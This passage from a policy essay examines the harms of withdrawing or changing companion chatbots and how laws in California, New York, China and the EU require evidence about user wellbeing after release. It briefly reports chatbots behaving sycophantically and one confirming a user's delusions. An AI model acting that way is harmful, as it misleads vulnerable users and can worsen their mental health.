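*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 30 cases between 2023 and 2026 when a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of these changes, so measures meant to protect users are a common cause of this kind of loss. Companies gave users adequate notice in ten cases and practical help, such as a way to save their conversations, in eight.

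For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used three other communities, devoted to films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to account for wider changes in mood. In a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety immediately rose by about 10%. The odds of suicidal expressions rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval ranged from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

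Do and colleagues usually included an event only if there was a record of users reacting badly, which probably makes the average effect look larger than it is. They acknowledge this limitation. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, searched four databases for research on losing an AI companion and ended up with only 14 studies, so the evidence is still limited.

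### Abrupt or gradual withdrawal

Practical help seems to reduce the harm. In Do and colleagues' analysis, loneliness rose more when companies offered no help, with the change multiplying the odds of a lonely post by about 1.5 compared with events where they did. The interval was wide, from about 1.1 to 2.1, and the difference faded over the following days. The researchers found no clear immediate benefit from notice alone, but 19 events are too few to rule one out.

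An experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026), which Do and colleagues describe, gives better evidence on advance notice. People who were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly, and the difference was larger among those who were more attached. But losing a chatbot after a year may be quite different.

Control may matter as well as time. According to Do and colleagues' summary, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that people's reactions depended partly on how much say they felt they had in what happened. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple form of control, which was to offer people a way back to their original companion after an update made it colder. The offer made the update seem less of a break with the past,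 but these people still mourned more than those whose companion had not changed, scoring about 39 compared with 16.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, a published retirement schedule and a short period in which both models are available. GPT-4o was removed twice, first suddenly and then with notice, but comparing the complaints would show little about the value of notice. Many users had moved on by the second removal in February, and those who remained were probably more attached.

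Gradual withdrawal also leaves people exposed to the harm for longer. Suppose a version causes h serious cases of harm a week while everyone uses it. Withdrawing it overnight would cause 150 cases of serious distress, while moving people off it steadily over eight weeks, with notice and help, would cause 50. During those eight weeks, half the users on average would still have the harmful version, adding 8 × h/2 = 4h cases. Gradual withdrawal is better if:

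50 + 4h < 150, so h < 25

With more than 25 cases a week, the developer should withdraw the version at once and focus on helping the people who miss it. The developer will know these numbers only roughly, but a rough comparison is better than assuming that either method is always kinder.

The developer can immediately stop offering the version to new users, who have not become attached to it, and apply partial fixes for everyone who still has it. Some attached users may need more than eight weeks. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a woman who considered herself married to her ChatGPT companion and was working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight.

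The woman in the new city might do best with a few weeks' notice, a copy of her conversations and a chance to try the replacement while she still has the old model. The man with the receipts should not have to wait weeks for a model that doesn't confirm his delusion, and carrying over his chatbot's stored notes about "your signals" could even harm him.

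## Rules that can require evidence after release

A developer has little commercial reason to spend months on a study that might show its chatbot makes people lonelier, so whether such studies happen depends largely on who can require them. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to follow users over time and report how they are doing. Most require safeguards, such as a plan for responding to suicidal users, or notices, such as a reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

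| Rule | Start date | Information the company must give regulators | Users' outcomes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026; reports from July 2027 | yearly count of crisis referrals, and its protocols | not required |
| California, Adam's Law | July 2027; first audits due by January 2029 | summary of an outside audit | not required |
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | no regular report | not required |
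| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | no regular report | not required |
| China, measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | safety assessment, including time spent by users | amount of use only |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | risk reports and serious incidents | monitoring required, but no set measure of wellbeing |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it could well cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

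From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. But 10,000 referrals could mean 10,000 people who each saw one, or 500 who each saw 20. The number could also rise because the chatbot had become better at recognising distress. The law limits the report to the listed items, so it can't include more useful data unless the legislature amends the law.

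An earlier draft would also have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to submit to regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law still requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require them to report the measurements.

Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support, brought back audits for children's safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*). The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluations of harms, including severe psychological or emotional harm, and explain the methods. The law sets no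 minimum length for a test and does not require real people to take part, so a developer could apparently comply by running simulated conversations for an afternoon.

Adam's Law requires one kind of study with real people. Every two years, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

The law also limits exposure directly. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use an operator's companion chatbots for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot generally can't draw on earlier conversations. Nobody has to check whether these limits reduce dependence. A developer could get some evidence by comparing users just under and just over 18, who are similar but have different protections.

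The outside auditor can see all documents reasonably needed for the audit and must describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards worked. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The public gets only a high-level summary. Auditors check whether an operator has met its legal duties, so they would have little basis for objecting if it had never followed users for three months. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit before 2032, which leaves out many smaller makers of companion apps.

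*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires them to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours in a long one, that they are not communicating with a human. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to WSHU (2025). The woman in the new city would see the notices, but she never thought she was typing to a person.

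New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, limits what a chatbot may do with children. It prohibits a dozen features, by Levy's count in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The prohibitions in the law's text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), include flattery or sycophancy, implying a personal relationship, and encouraging a child to withdraw from other people. A chatbot also may not use personal information that a child gave it in a previous session. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

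The attorney general could prove a violation of such a ban from a transcript, without showing that the child became dependent. But the law does not define sycophancy, and enforcers who looked for gushing language would miss sober replies that endorse bad decisions. The law also doesn't require anyone to find out whether children are better off afterwards, and it doesn't cover adults like the man with the receipts.

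### China's trigger at 100,000 users

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that providers may not induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or design a service to replace social contact. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content comes from an AI. It must also show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use.

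To meet these duties, a provider needs a way to recognise dependence, but it can largely choose its own. It must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launching a service, after a major change due to new technology, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, lists what the assessment should focus on, including the number of users, their ages, how long they use the service, complaints, and how the provider handles emergencies.

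Time spent using a chatbot can help identify people at risk, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot harmed them. The regulator could ask providers for more evidence without making the requirement impossible to meet. A service with 100,000 users could easily run a trial that measures average dependence, which needs about 400 people in each group. In principle, it could even find the 67,200 people needed to detect a doubling in signs of psychosis or mania.

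The measures exclude work assistants, question-answering services and other products that do not provide ongoing emotional interaction. This boundary is hard to apply to a general chatbot, because someone may start by asking it about bus routes and later confide in it every evening.

The highest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000. Zhao and colleagues would have paid participants about $26,000 if everyone in their two-week experiment had complied, so a fine alone would not give a company enough reason to pay for a long study. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger incentive. A provider that discovers a major safety risk must itself restrict features or suspend the service.

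### Monitoring and incident reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks to public health or safety, for example) and to report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

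Developers that sign the code agree to keep monitoring a model after release, which they can do by collecting user feedback, talking to affected groups or analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer could use these methods to track users' wellbeing, but the code does not require it. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, and could decide that widespread dependence is one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, although they must define the limits in advance.

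The code's incident rules are more specific. A developer should report a death within 10 days of establishing or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's mental or physical health within 15 days. However, Latham & Watkins note that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting.

Incident reports suit sudden harms with a clear transcript. With a slow harm, a developer can often truthfully say it doesn't know whether its model was involved. If a new version raised the rate of psychosis or mania by a quarter, no single case would show it. The developer would have to compare groups of users, but the code doesn't require a holdback group.

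### Federal agencies in the United States

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It wanted to know how the companies measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers, both before and after release (*FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions*, 2025).

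The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must report what they already know, but they do not have to run new studies. A company that has never surveyed its users can say so, which would be worth knowing. Such inquiries can also be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024, a period in which several generations of chatbot could be released and replaced.

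The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand clinical evidence, but only for products intended to diagnose or treat illness. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, including what evidence they should need before approval and how to monitor them afterwards. The committee advises the agency and cannot impose requirements. A general chatbot sold without medical claims would usually remain outside the FDA's rules, even if many people use it as a therapist.

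### What courts and outside assessors can see

Courts can force a company to hand over records that it would not otherwise publish. California's courts are coordinating cases against OpenAI, which allows one judge to manage similar lawsuits from different counties together. To help establish how much the company knew, plaintiffs could seek the results of the April 2025 A/B test, the staff messages about sycophancy, and any flags that OpenAI's systems raised on the accounts of people who came to harm.

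The lawsuits are less likely to establish how many people a chatbot has harmed. Lawyers can obtain an old A/B test but can't add questions about loneliness to it. A judge may also keep documents confidential, or the parties may settle before trial. A settlement can still produce evidence if it requires publication. When US states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, the companies had to put millions of internal documents online. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 could seek similar terms and also ask for a long study.

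Anthropic and OpenAI have also voluntarily given access to some outside evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

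Neither company is yet known to have included long-term effects on users in an assessor's scope. METR has mainly studied what models can do. Transluce is the most natural candidate for this work because it has run tests with simulated users in crisis. An assessor inside either company could ask whether a holdback group exists, what its members were asked and whether the company stopped any study early. But to learn how users are doing, it would need their consent and either access to survey results or permission to contact them.

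### Wait for long studies, or release on condition?

Since no one currently has to produce slow evidence, the main policy dispute is about when to require it. One proposal would hold back wide release until long studies are finished. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. A new version may cause serious harm that begins only after weeks of use.
2. A long study with a limited number of people would reveal the harm.
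3. Once everyone has the version, the harm is widespread and hard to reverse.
4. People lose less by waiting than they risk from an early release.

The evidence for delayed harm is fairly good for attachment, which was still rising in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial, and much weaker for psychosis. A few hundred people in each group are enough to study average dependence, but detecting a rare harm takes tens of thousands, so anyone who insists on waiting for evidence about rare harms is in practice asking for a limited release. The protests and distress over the removal of GPT-4o are good evidence that a release is hard to reverse.

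The weakest premise in the argument for delaying a release is that waiting does little harm. If OpenAI had held back its October 2025 update to GPT-5 for a 12-week trial, most users would have spent those weeks with the older version, which by the company's estimate gave nearly three times as many bad replies about psychosis, mania and delusions. Users also miss ordinary improvements, such as better answers to practical questions, and some will switch to a rival that has done no long study. A requirement that applied to every developer would avoid that last problem. Waiting is easier to defend when an update makes a chatbot warmer than when it corrects a known danger.

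The other proposal is to release a model in stages, on condition that the developer completes the studies. Its supporters need these premises:

1. The early stages expose few enough people to limit the harm.
2. They produce evidence that smaller studies cannot.
3. The developer finishes the studies and reports the results.
4. Someone acts if the results are bad.

Giving a new version to fewer people in the early stages greatly limits the harm it can do. Suppose the version doubles a harm from 0.08% to 0.16% of users within 12 weeks. If 40,000 people have it, about 32 more of them will be harmed than with the old version. If 500 million people had it, the number would be 400,000. The developer should be open about the fact that gathering evidence this way can harm people. A staged release can also provide better evidence than a small trial, if the developer assigns versions at random and keeps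 a holdback group.

An invented example shows how the costs compare. A developer thinks there is a probability p that a new version is worse than the old one. If it is worse, giving it to everyone would cause 100 extra cases of serious harm a week, and withdrawing it later would cause another 500. If it is better, it would prevent 40 cases a week. Assume for now that everyone learns the truth after 26 weeks. Immediate release to everyone and waiting would then have these expected costs:

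cost of release = p × (100 × 26 + 500) = 3,100p

cost of waiting = (1 − p) × 40 × 26 = 1,040(1 − p)

If p is 20%, the expected number of cases is 620 with release and 832 with waiting, so release is better. If p is 30%, the numbers are 930 and 728, so waiting is better. The two options are equal when p is about 25%. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree on the ethics and differ only in their estimates of p.

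Giving the version to 10% of users for the 26 weeks would result in 0.1 × 620 + 0.9 × 832, or about 811 cases, when p is 20%. This falls between the other two results, as it would for any value of p, so on these figures alone a staged release is never better than both alternatives. But the figures assume that everyone learns the truth anyway. After an immediate release to everyone, with no comparison group, the developer might never learn that the version was harmful, and people would go on using it. A staged release has an advantage here only if the developer finishes the study.

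### How often promised drug studies get finished

Drug companies have often left such studies unfinished for years. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires the maker to do more research or accepts a promise to do so. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) followed up 614 of these studies that companies had taken on in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed 54% of them and had not started 20%.

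The closest parallel to a conditional chatbot release is accelerated approval. Under it, the FDA approves a drug for a serious illness because it improves a proxy measure, such as the size of a tumour, and the company must then confirm that patients benefit. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general counted 278 such approvals since 1992. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original deadline. The trials for many of the other 69 were not due yet.

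Regulators can also finish the process without answering the original question. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, but confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%). Companies or the FDA had withdrawn ten. A chatbot developer could similarly promise to study wellbeing and then report user satisfaction instead.

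Chatbot studies should be easier to finish in some respects, because recruitment would be quick and 12 weeks is short compared with most cancer trials. But drug companies fall behind even though a regulator can fine them or withdraw approval, and no US agency has comparable power over a general chatbot. Delay would also do more damage, because a study finished three years late would probably concern a model nobody uses.

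Drug trials stall partly because patients have little incentive to accept random assignment once they can get the drug anyway. Congress responded in 2022 by letting the FDA require a confirming trial to be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require a developer to assign the holdback group and complete the first survey before the first stage begins. Permission to expand would then depend on the results, so a developer who failed to finish the study would have to keep its model at 40,000 users instead of 500 million. The company would lose money by delaying the study, whereas it would lose almost nothing by delaying a report it had promised to deliver after full release.

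Such a rule would still need exceptions for urgent corrections. A developer that discovers its current model is encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves should be able to send a correction to everyone at once and study its effects afterwards. The regulator would have to check that companies did not describe every update as a correction, and it would need staff who could judge whether a questionnaire measured dependence or how much people liked the chatbot.
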